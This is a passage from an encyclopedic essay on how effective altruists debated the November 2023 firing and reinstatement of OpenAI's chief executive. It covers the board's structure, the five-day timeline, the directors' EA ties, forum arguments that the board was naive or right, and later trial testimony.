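# Effective altruist post-mortems on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

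## The firing, the directors and the forums that argued about it

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Effective altruists then argued for months, mostly in public, over whether the board had blundered or had been right but lost, and how much their own movement was responsible for the crisis.

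### What the board was for

Unlike most company boards, OpenAI's did not answer to shareholders. The founders set OpenAI up as a nonprofit in 2015 because, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they did not want a single for-profit company to hold the technology they hoped to build, artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems "that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Donations fell far short of the cost of computing, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, capped their returns, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of the whole organization.

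Five months before the directors fired him, Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that each director must perform their fiduciary duties (the legal duties a director owes to those the organisation serves) to further the mission. He wrote that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Independent directors held no equity, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no board seat.

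The founding documents also support this view. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, collects the relevant passages. The articles of incorporation rule out "the private gain of any person". When OpenAI announced its 2019 structure, it said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the charter first, even at the cost of their own financial stake. In the charter, OpenAI even promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to AGI first. The letter advocates against a later restructuring, but it takes these passages from OpenAI's own statements.

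So the directors did not have to show that firing Altman was good for business, and the decision could still have been proper even if it cost investors a fortune. They could also act quickly, since the bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. But it is not obvious that a duty to the mission allowed them to wreck the organisation that was supposed to carry it out. Platformer argued both that the board's job was to ignore money in favour of safe development and that it had failed entirely as a steward of OpenAI as an institution. Much of the later argument among effective altruists is about how to weigh those two judgments.

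OpenAI has since restructured. According to its *Built to benefit everyone*, a nonprofit foundation now controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its commercial one. The disputes of 2023 and 2024 concern the earlier structure.

### Five days in November

The board had shrunk to six people during 2023. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March, and two more directors left the same year. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outside directors. The outside directors needed one insider's vote to reach a majority of four and remove Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

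Around noon on Friday 17 November, the four told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They announced it soon afterwards, with almost no notice to Microsoft. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in its responsibilities, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on in his other role, but he resigned within hours.

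On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision to fire Altman was "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board" and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. By then, investors were pressing for Altman's return.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to OpenAI's offices, wearing a guest pass, for talks about coming back. The talks failed, and the board named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place. All four directors signed a memo to staff saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety and that its reasoning was completely different,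 but he did not say what it was.

On Monday 20 November, nearly all of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft was offering them jobs. Sutskever apologised for his part in the firing and signed the letter too, so the board no longer had the majority that had removed Altman.

Late in the evening of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board. PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reported that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would lead the board and that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, would join it. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo stayed, taking the remaining seat.

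The crisis formally ended on 29 November, when OpenAI confirmed Altman's reinstatement and the three-member board (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*). Messages to staff from Altman and Taylor, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, set out the terms. Murati returned to her old job, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened. In December Taylor named WilmerHale as the law firm for the review. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, the same month OpenAI published a summary of the review's findings.

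During this time the public learned almost nothing about what Altman had supposedly been less than candid about. As a result, much of what effective altruists wrote in the first weeks had to be guesswork.

### The four who voted

Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI as well as its chief scientist, and the only one of the four on its payroll.

Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. His connection to EA is weak and comes through Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of EA. The two worked together at Facebook in its early years, and D'Angelo sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana. According to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in *Tasha McCauley* on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, he never explicitly identified with EA or with the movement concerned about AI risk.

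Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology when OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment to the board. She had earlier been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy, a large EA-linked grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017.

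Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who also sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The evidence for her seat is a little informal. SiebeRozendal, a commenter on the EA Forum, gave it as her affiliation the day after the firing, and LittleSis' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a page in an online database of who sits on which boards, also links her to the charity. If this is right, McCauley helped govern one of the movement's central institutions, which made her tie to EA closer in one respect than that of Toner, who had once worked for an EA funder.

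### Effective altruism, its neighbours and FTX

EA is a set of ideas and also a network of organisations, donors and people. A person can share the ideas without belonging to the network, or the reverse, which complicates later arguments about whether somebody "is" an effective altruist. The network began with an interest in making philanthropy more rigorous, and its funders were paying for research on the long-term consequences of AI years before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. They feared that progress might speed up suddenly and produce systems far more capable than people before anyone had prepared for them.

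Many effective altruists also belong to the rationalist community, a group centred on the website LessWrong whose members care about clear reasoning and, in many cases, about the dangers of advanced AI. Many other people belong to only one of the two groups. Most of the post-mortems appeared on LessWrong or on the EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. Both are public discussion sites where anyone can register, post, comment and vote.

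These readers had already been through one scandal, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading EA donor who said he was getting rich in order to give the money away. He had defrauded his customers of billions of dollars, and a jury convicted him about two weeks before the OpenAI board acted. When a second crisis involving people linked to EA began, almost exactly a year after the first, people inside the movement already knew roughly how the press would cover it. On the Monday after the firing, Platformer's explanation of the board introduced Toner and McCauley as people who had worked in effective altruism and turned to Bankman-Fried in the next sentence.

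Commenters were nervous in the first EA Forum thread about the firing, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, which Larks (2023) opened within hours of the news. On the Saturday, JWS warned that the San Francisco Bay Area, which had been one of the friendliest places in the world for EA, could turn hostile to it, and told effective altruists there to be careful. By Monday, HenryStanley thought the affair looked "pretty bad for EA" and expected a lot of reputational damage, especially if the board stayed silent. NickLaing wondered whether some good might come of it if it pushed effective altruists out of the habit of seeking influence inside AI companies, though he did not think this likely.

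### Where the arguments took place

The main discussions, in order:

- **November 2023, EA Forum.** The thread by Larks opened on the 17th and drew comments for a week. Others followed as the news changed.
- **November 2023, LessWrong.** Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific writer on AI, posted two long round-ups, *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* and *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*. By the 22nd people on the EA Forum were sending each other there for the facts.
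- **January 2024, Astral Codex Ten.** Scott Alexander, the blog's author and probably the best-known rationalist writer, published an essay against drawing large lessons from single dramatic events.
- **March 2024, EA Forum.** A further round of threads came in the month when OpenAI published the summary of the WilmerHale review.
- **2024, LessWrong.** The disputes continued through the year, with more to go on after Toner gave her own account of the firing in May.

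These comments and scores are weak evidence of what effective altruists in general believed. Commenters choose to take part, and both sites give more weight to votes from users with more standing, so a score of 50 does not mean fifty people. In the thread by Larks, titotal wrote that if Lightcap's memo was accurate, the board had made "a huge mess of things", and got 17 points. SiebeRozendal replied that it was premature to judge on so little information, and got 51. Another commenter, andrewpei, wrote that Twitter was full of people attacking EA that same weekend. Forum voters seem to have been more patient with the board than Twitter users were.

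Votes were not much of a guide to accuracy either. One of the better-received early comments, at 52 points, was Minh Nguyen's copy of an anonymous Reddit post by someone who claimed to be close to the situation. Chris Leong read the same account's other posts and commented that they were unconvincing, which got 15 points. JWS reported that the board was apparently negotiating with Altman about a return, then withdrew the claim when another user, Linch, challenged it, but later accounts describe such negotiations. Some of the speculation was odd. *The national security dimension of OpenAI's leadership*, a LessWrong post, looked for McCauley's intelligence connections and noted that her husband had played Edward Snowden in a film.

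The people who knew what had happened were mostly silent. Toner declined to comment to Platformer. Former employees had reason to keep quiet because OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose their equity. Outsiders learned of this only in May 2024. A forum thread from those months therefore shows how some thoughtful outsiders reasoned with very little information, but it is poor evidence about Altman or the board. Judging the directors requires looking at what came out afterwards, some of it under oath.

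Four positions recur in these discussions, and many people held more than one. Some argued that the directors were naive about power and handled the firing badly, whatever their reasons for it. Others replied that the board was right to remove a chief executive it could not trust, and that losing the fight did not make the decision wrong. Critics of Open Philanthropy traced the mistake to 2017, when it gave a grant to OpenAI, then still purely a nonprofit, and gained a seat on the board of an organisation that was trying to build AGI. Still others argued that the movement had little to answer for, because Toner and McCauley had acted as directors of OpenAI, not on behalf of effective altruism.

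## The charge that the board was naive and handled the firing badly

Many effective altruists who thought Altman might have deserved to lose his job still thought the directors had botched his removal. This charge is separate from whether the board was right to fire him, since directors can have excellent reasons for firing a chief executive and still do it so badly that he returns within a week.

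The charge has four parts. The board publicly accused Altman of dishonesty without offering proof. It gave the staff no warning and Microsoft almost none. It did not foresee that Altman and his allies would fight back, and it stayed silent while it lost support. Critics tended to treat these as a single complaint, but evidence that came out between 2024 and 2026 considerably weakens some parts and strengthens others.

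### The case as the critics made it

titotal made the most complete early version of this charge on the Sunday, in the EA Forum thread by Larks, writing that the directors had "taken a shot without any ammunition" and had not realised that the other side could shoot back. The complaint was that the directors apparently thought they could skip what most boards of billion-dollar companies do, which is to tell their partners before a big decision, give literal reasons for firing someone, and then work to sell the decision to the public. titotal thought such customs often exist for good reasons, which is an awkward point for a movement that likes to question convention.

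A day earlier, titotal had argued that either the directors had a clear-cut case against Altman or they had mishandled the situation. Boards rarely rebuke a departing chief executive in public, and usually say something bland about a difference of vision. In titotal's view, a board that chooses to say "not consistently candid" must be able to defend those words to its employees and to Microsoft, even if it tells the public nothing more. Sharmake, another commenter, also thought the directors had probably overreached by making a harsh statement about Altman's honesty without enough evidence, and attributed this to inexperience.

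A commenter called Fermi–Dirac Distribution criticised the board's lack of foresight, arguing that Altman was one of the best-connected people in Bay Area technology and could easily start a new company or push the board into resigning. Bettors on the prediction market Manifold were already giving a 50% chance that he would return as chief executive and a 38% chance that he would start another AI company. The commenter concluded that the directors had been unable to think "even just two steps ahead". The odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because the bettors had already seen the uproar that the directors would have had to predict. Greg_Colbourn replied that starting a rival would still set Altman back a few months, which could matter a great deal if AGI was close. That is a reasonable defence against the prospect of a new company, but it doesn't address Altman's return to OpenAI, which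 is what happened.

JWS wrote on the Monday that the backlash was so strong partly because the firing seemed to come out of nowhere. People assumed that more would be revealed, but nothing was. JWS granted that the charter probably gave the board the right to act, but thought that it was losing "credibility and legitimacy" by refusing to explain itself inside or outside the company. HenryStanley thought the board's refusal to give the staff any written evidence of wrongdoing was a bad sign. Another commenter, close to despair, wrote "It is a disaster for EA" and pleaded with anyone who knew Toner or McCauley to ask them to reconsider, and to admit it and step down if they had made a mistake.

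The best argument about the silence came four months later, in the comments on *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* (Howard, 2024), which shared the news that Altman was rejoining the board. Somebody asked what had gone wrong with EA's involvement in OpenAI. One person replied that it wasn't clear anything had, and that people might simply have managed a difficult situation as well as they could. Another disagreed, saying the lack of communication looked like a self-inflicted mistake.

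This commenter thought the directors needed to have their reasons ready, at least for the employees, because they had suddenly fired a man who did not want to leave. The commenter had heard people defend the board's silence by comparing it with departures in which a company says only that its chief executive wants to spend more time with his family. But in those cases the board and the executive have usually agreed that he will go, and keeping quiet lets both save face. OpenAI's directors had no such agreement. The commenter had talked to a couple of employees and was fairly convinced that they really were in the dark, and that this was one of their main frustrations.

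The same commenter also thought it unlikely that the directors were guarding a secret about AI safety. People at OpenAI were familiar with the idea that some information is dangerous to spread, so the board could have said it had a secret without revealing it. If the directors were keeping quiet as part of a bargain, they did not seem to have got anything in return. That last claim is slightly too strong, because the November deal brought an independent review and kept Altman off the board for a few months, though nothing suggests that the directors got those terms in exchange for their silence.

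Another commenter agreed more harshly, arguing that the directors had a reason good enough to persuade Sutskever to take a drastic step but shared it with almost nobody, which "eventually lost them everything". The commenter called this "staggering incompetency".

### The replies

The most common reply was that the critics did not know enough to judge. John G. Halstead told JWS on the Monday that "we basically have no good information", as JWS's repeated retractions showed. By then JWS had withdrawn the claim about negotiations with Altman and another that Shear had accepted the job without knowing why the board had fired Altman. JWS answered that two corrections were not so many and took a break from the thread, but still found the silence strange. Later that week a commenter called Pablo told Fermi–Dirac Distribution that there had been no evidence at the time for calling the board "grossly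 unprofessional", and that the claim now looked wrong as well as unjustified.

Halstead was right to criticize JWS's reasoning, which relied partly on a photograph of Altman wearing a guest pass and a tweet that its author had since deleted. But the claim about negotiations was probably true. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a text message in which Altman asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

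This reply is also only a partial defence of the board. The critics had so little information largely because the directors would not give them any. That was a good reason to suspend judgement on whether Altman was dishonest, or on how carefully the board had prepared, but it hardly answers the complaint that the board explained too little.

Others accepted that the directors were inexperienced but did not think this made them reckless. One commenter in the first thread could accept that they were out of their depth, but argued that inexperience is "only unforgivable if it comes combined with hubris". The commenter suspected that many people were angry because they assumed only hubris would lead a board to remove such a successful chief executive without clear evidence of wrongdoing.

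The commenter replied that leaving Altman alone also carried risks. OpenAI's nonprofit board had always served as a kind of seal of approval, reassuring people who might otherwise have been suspicious of a technology company trying to build AGI. If the directors no longer trusted Altman and did nothing, he would keep benefiting from a seal they no longer believed in. This is a strong argument for doing something about Altman but a much weaker one for the way the board did it, and the commenter conceded that there might have been better ways to handle it.

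The March commenter who argued against the directors' silence also offered a possible excuse for it. They might have felt completely out of their depth and doubled down on keeping quiet, perhaps on bad advice, since lawyers tend to tell their clients to say nothing. The commenter who saw staggering incompetency thought this was probably what had happened, but did not think it excused anyone. This commenter compared it to the case of the presidents of Harvard, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, who had done themselves great damage before Congress a few months earlier, possibly because they were repeating lines that lawyers had cleared.

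Lawyers mostly think about what a client might have to answer for in court. The immediate danger to OpenAI's board was a staff revolt, and the caution that protects a client in court can bring down a board facing a revolt. Still, the role of legal advice was a guess in March 2024, and a different explanation for the board's silence later gained more support.

### The comparison with FTX

One commenter in the first thread called the firing "another SBF situation", a reference to Sam Bankman-Fried. The commenter wrote, "Some EAs get control over billions of dollars, and act completely irresponsibly."

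The reply granted that the firing might resemble FTX in how badly it turned out for EA, but argued that it was not obvious that the directors had acted irresponsibly, let alone as irresponsibly as Bankman-Fried. It said that Sutskever, who was not one of the EA-linked directors, had probably initiated the firing. It added that the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its valuation. If they believed that Altman was working against the mission, firing him might have been responsible "even if it turns out to be bad ex post", meaning judged by its results.

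The guess about Sutskever has held up fairly well. Toner testified that the starting point was Sutskever contacting her with serious concerns about Altman, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), a live blog of a trial over OpenAI's future.

The charge is wrong as a comparison of the directors' conduct with Bankman-Fried's. He defrauded his customers, while the directors used a power that the bylaws gave them. The outside directors held no equity, and most of the directors lost their seats. But in both cases, a few people with ties to EA held power over a very large organisation, used it in a way that shocked outsiders, and left the rest of the movement to deal with the damage to its reputation. Effective altruists understandably felt that similarity strongly, a year after FTX.

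But the cases also differ, because nobody with the authority to stop FTX's founder did so in time, while OpenAI's directors thought they had caught their chief executive misleading them and tried to remove him. Someone who had learned from FTX to act early on signs of dishonesty could reasonably have admired the board's decision while despairing of how the board carried it out.

### The evidence the board had

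Much of the later evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed in 2024. He claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable goals, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in the spring of 2026. Sutskever and Altman testified, and jurors watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati. Most of these people had a reputation to protect, so their accounts of one another should be treated with some caution.

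The testimony makes it hard to argue that the board had no evidence against Altman. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Sutskever told the court he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. In an earlier deposition, he had said that the outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots. According to Field, the result was a 52-page memo, and much of the material came from Murati.

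A Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey had already described this evidence in March 2025. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on the article, says that Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour, mostly with screenshots from Murati's Slack. The directors clearly had evidence against Altman, though whether it proved that he deserved to go is a matter for the defence of the board.

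The day after the firing, Lukas_Gloor made a good guess in the first thread about why the board could not point to clear evidence. Perhaps there was no single outrageous lie, and Altman had kept placating worried colleagues with promises of future precautions that came to nothing, until they felt deceived. Such a case can be quite strong and still be very hard to convey to outsiders, because each incident has an innocent explanation. This fits Toner's testimony that the firing resulted from a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour, rather than from any one action.

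This deals with the first half of titotal's dilemma, because a board can have serious evidence without one clear-cut offence. It does less for the second half. The directors could have explained a firing for embezzlement in one sentence, but a pattern needs examples, and a subtler pattern needs more of them. The directors made a serious accusation in public without giving any. Quartz (2026) reported Altman's testimony that they gave him little justification either, beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Altman is hardly a neutral witness, but the board told everybody else roughly the same thing.

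### The secrecy before the vote

Toner explained the lack of warning in a podcast interview in May 2024. The directors expected that if Altman suspected what they were planning, he would do everything he could to undermine the board, so they told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers.

This is a decent explanation for the secrecy up to the vote. The plan would have failed without all four votes. A writer on LessWrong argued during the crisis that Altman had been trying to get Toner off the board, and that the directors had the votes to act first only briefly. Under those conditions, telling Microsoft beforehand could easily have prevented the firing.

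It also changes what the charge of naivety can mean. The directors foresaw that Altman would fight and prepared for him to try to block his firing, but they seem to have missed that he could fight just as well after the vote. They were much less ready for him to seek reinstatement with most of the company behind him.

Secrecy also does not explain every step the board skipped. Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report Toner's testimony that the directors made their decision without hearing Altman's or Brockman's side, getting their personnel files, or consulting Microsoft, other investors or customers. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing, had made a similar criticism in 2024. Some of these steps might have tipped Altman off. But once he knew he had been fired, the board no longer needed secrecy and could have immediately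 given Microsoft and the staff a proper explanation.

Sutskever said in his deposition that "the process was rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters. He said that Toner and McCauley did not always attend meetings in person and that he had not had much contact with them before the crisis. He had voted with these directors and then signed the letter demanding their resignation, so he had some reason to blame their inexperience. But he already had reservations about the method at the time. A commenter in the thread by Larks shared reporting from the staff meeting after the firing, where somebody asked Sutskever whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company. He agreed that there was "a not ideal element to it".

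The process could be rushed even after a year of gathering evidence, because the directors had spent a long time on whether Altman was honest and apparently very little on what would happen in the days after they fired him.

### Murati as source and ally

The plan depended on Mira Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Field reports that on 16 November, the day before they told Altman, all four directors signed a document that ended his employment and made her interim chief executive. Mowshowitz relays the Journal's reporting that the board was counting on her support. She was a senior executive who knew the staff, and she could have told them that the complaints about Altman were real, because some of them were hers.

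She did not do this. On Sunday night and into Monday, she instead exchanged dozens of text messages with Altman about how he might return, and told him she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". On Monday morning she wrote to Microsoft's technology chief that they were close to getting the board to resign. Her name was first on the letter in which employees threatened to leave.

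Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati told the directors that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could legitimise the decision, and did not seem to understand that she was the one who could do so.

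Murati recalls that the board would not properly explain its decision. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She feared the company "completely blowing up". Robertson and colleagues also report her saying that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

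These accounts disagree about who let whom down, but either way the board was at fault for apparently never establishing whether Murati would defend the firing to the staff. The directors knew that she had complained about Altman and took this as a sign that she would support his removal, but many people complain about bosses they do not want fired. Field describes a September 2022 document, apparently shared with Altman, in which Murati criticised the constant panic and changes of priority under his management. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly and to get better informed before intervening. This reads like an attempt to repair a working relationship. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

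If it was too risky to ask Murati whether she would back the firing, the board had good reason not to build its plan around her. The board's defenders might say it could not ask because she worked for Altman and might have told him, but assuming her support was also risky.

It's less clear when the directors told her their reasons. According to the Journal, as Mowshowitz reports it, they didn't tell her why they had fired Altman even when they asked her to take over from him. Yet by the night between Sunday and Monday she was texting Altman that the board had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Both could be true if the directors explained their reasons only after she had started working for his return. By then the explanation was probably of little use, since they were about to replace her with Shear.

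The directors do not seem to have had a settled plan for what to do without Murati. Toner testified that during the crisis they discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. According to Field and Lopatto, she called this an option worth considering "among our set of difficult options". This looks improvised, though directors with a duty to a mission might reasonably consider ideas that an ordinary board would not.

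One piece of evidence against the charge of naivety is Murati's statement to Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", as long as he did not have his hand on AGI. Murati was paraphrasing the directors in a tense exchange with Altman, whom she was helping, so her account may be unfair to them. If it is accurate, the directors had by then noticed the threat of mass resignations and were prepared to accept them, which would make their position on the staff revolt less naive but more alarming to the staff.

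### The reasons for the silence

The Journal's reporting also gives the best explanation for the board's silence. The directors felt they could not say where their information came from, because so much of it came from Murati. According to the account Mowshowitz relays, Murati had reason to be nervous. After she complained about Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board.

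This is a serious reason, and the critics in 2023 could not have known it. The March 2024 commenter had said it was hard to see what the directors were trading off against openness. By the Journal's account, it was the safety of a confidential source. Exposing an executive who had brought complaints to the board would probably have discouraged others from doing the same.

But protecting Murati explains only part of the board's silence, because some of its reasons for firing Altman did not depend on her. Toner had learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Altman had not told the board about his ownership of the OpenAI startup fund. He had said that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. He had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley denied saying. The directors knew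 these things from their own dealings with Altman and could have cited one or two without mentioning Murati or anything she had passed on. They could have explained the ChatGPT example in one sentence, and any employee would have understood it.

Lawyers might also have worried about a defamation suit, and each example would have given Altman's allies something to dispute. Even so, the directors would have been in a stronger position arguing about particular facts than asking people to trust them.

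Confidentiality also did not justify keeping Murati herself uninformed, as Mowshowitz, who is very sympathetic to the decision to fire Altman, points out. Telling her about her own complaints could not have exposed her. If the directors had spoken honestly with her when they offered her the job, she could have decided whether she was willing to defend the decision, and they would have had warning if she was not.

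Murati also bears some responsibility. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. If the board had promised to protect her as a source, only she could release it from that promise. She was asking for a better justification for the firing when she could have provided part of it herself. Critics who blamed the silence entirely on the directors overlooked her part in it, but the directors had still acted before finding out whether she would speak.

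Mowshowitz accepts that the board botched the execution, especially by not sharing information in time. But he thinks this is the wrong thing to dwell on, because the people who made the mistakes have gone and Altman still runs OpenAI. He worries that readers will enjoy laughing at the losers and forget what Altman did. That is fair enough if the question is who should run OpenAI, but effective altruists also had to ask how far to trust those board members elsewhere. One of the March 2024 commenters pointed out that Toner and McCauley still held two of the five seats on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

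## The defence that the board was right to fire Altman

Some of the directors' firmest defenders, Mowshowitz among them, concede that the board handled the firing badly and defend only the decision itself.

Defenders of the firing argue that the directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, not its investors. That duty required them to supervise Altman, which they couldn't do if they didn't believe what he told them. Defenders also argue that waiting was unsafe, because the public would have continued to take some comfort from the nonprofit board's oversight after the directors had lost confidence in him.

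This is hard to fault as an account of what a nonprofit board is for. Whether it justified firing Altman depends on how badly he had misled the directors and his own executives. The evidence on that is far better now than it was in November 2023, though it is messier than Altman's critics often suggest.

### The duty to the mission

Defenders appealed to the mission almost at once. In the thread by Larks, andrewpei wrote that if the board thought Altman was taking the company in an unsafe direction, it was good that they had acted and that something other than shareholder value was guiding AI development for the time being. The commenter who rejected the comparison with FTX suggested that the charge of irresponsibility might apply better to the investors and others trying to bring Altman back than to the board.

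Sutskever gave the same justification after the firing. When employees asked whether it was a coup, he said it was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". In their Sunday memo, the four directors called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

Mowshowitz, writing that week in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, listed things Altman had done that a board might reasonably think conflicted with the mission. Altman had been raising money from Saudi investors for a chip company while running OpenAI, and OpenAI had reportedly lobbied to strip meaningful requirements for the most general AI models out of the European Union's AI Act. Mowshowitz also argued that if the employees who left to found Anthropic, partly over safety, were right to leave, Altman wasn't following the charter, and if they were wrong, he had created a rival and made the race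 worse. Those aren't the only possibilities, since people can leave a company for reasons that are nobody's fault. The other items on the list are business strategy that a safety-minded director could well dislike, but the directors did not give any of them as their reason.

A duty to the mission can even allow for the company's destruction. After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever confirmed this in an October 2025 deposition, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, and recalled that she had put it even more directly. Her critics used the remark against her for months. Mowshowitz defended it. He took her to mean that OpenAI under Altman's complete control, rushing ahead without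 taking safety seriously enough, might be worse for the mission than no OpenAI at all, not that destroying OpenAI would achieve its mission.

Toner was right in principle, because a charity that exists to make AGI benefit humanity has no duty to survive if its survival makes that less likely. But to act on that principle, the directors had to believe that OpenAI's survival was actually making it less likely. Sutskever, who had voted with her, testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no. Many of the staff would probably have followed Altman to Microsoft and continued similar work there, outside the control of any nonprofit board, which would not obviously have helped the mission.

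### Supervising someone you do not believe

The second step in the argument doesn't depend on any view about AI risk. Mowshowitz pointed out that a nonprofit board has very little power apart from choosing its own members and hiring or firing the chief executive. It depends on management for most of what it knows. If a chief executive gives directors false information about which products have passed a safety review, they can't tell whether the company is following its own rules, so they can't oversee it effectively.

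One commenter on Mowshowitz's post accepted much of this but didn't see why the directors had to choose between firing Altman on the spot and letting him take over. The commenter argued that, with four of the six votes, they could have removed Altman or Brockman from the board and left both in their jobs, or appointed more directors who agreed with them. They could have publicly backed Toner and asked Altman for a plan to catch up with Anthropic on safety.

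Another commenter answered that none of this would have stopped Altman from trying to take control of the board. He would still have been running the company, and the majority of four was fragile. Sutskever changed sides within days, and D'Angelo apparently helped negotiate Altman's return. The directors expected Altman to win control eventually, even if not that week.

This explains why half-measures might have failed, but not why the directors refused to hear Altman before they voted. A third commenter thought the honourable course was to call a meeting of all six directors, tell Altman and Brockman what the four were considering, and ask why they should not do it. The commenter suspected that the four were afraid Altman would talk one of them out of it, and asked whether anyone should take such a momentous decision with so little confidence in it. To the commenter, they had behaved almost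 as if Altman were the hostile superintelligent AI in an old rationalist thought experiment, trying to talk them into letting him out of a box.

The fear was realistic, given how soon Sutskever reversed himself. But a hearing can also show whether an accusation is true, and nobody had checked some of the accusations the directors were considering.

### The seal of approval

The most original argument for the board came from the commenter in Larks's thread who had said that inexperience was forgivable without hubris. The commenter argued that leaving a successful chief executive alone was not the cautious choice many people thought it was.

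If the directors deferred to Altman, he could continue to gain leverage over the company and the board, for instance by starting or investing in computing companies, as some rumours suggested he was doing. He would also keep the goodwill that the nonprofit board had earned from people who might otherwise have concluded that OpenAI's founders were endangering the world for power, money or a place in history. That goodwill had become more valuable by 2023, because ChatGPT had frightened many people and AI risk was becoming a public concern.

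Effective altruists had a particular reason to care about this. The commenter believed the movement had arguably been crucial in helping OpenAI get such a board, partly by getting Elon Musk to think about AI risk. If so, the movement was partly responsible for the reassurance the board provided. Directors who no longer trusted Altman but kept quiet would be vouching for him to a public that could not check for itself.

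The commenter's support depended on the directors' motives, a condition that some later defenders dropped. Nobody outside the board knew what the directors had been thinking. The commenter could support them if they had put on their "board members hats" and tried to do the job properly, but would disapprove if they had thought of the firing as a coup.

Altman's own public statements support the idea that the board served as a seal of approval. In his 2025 commentary on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Mowshowitz recalls that Altman had said repeatedly before the crisis that the board could fire him and that this was important. These statements gave people some reason to worry less about him, and they would have been misleading if the directors did not believe what he told them.

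The seal-of-approval argument rules out staying on in silence, but not resigning. An auditor who has stopped believing a company's accounts shouldn't sign them, but can resign and explain why. OpenAI's outside directors could have done the same, which would have withdrawn their approval with much less risk to the company. The obvious objection is that Altman would then have filled the empty seats and faced no check. The case for firing him instead of resigning in protest therefore has to rest on the value of keeping control of the board.

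### The attempt to remove Toner

Mowshowitz's central claim in November 2023 was that the crisis was a fight for control of OpenAI and that Altman had started it. The fight centred on an academic paper.

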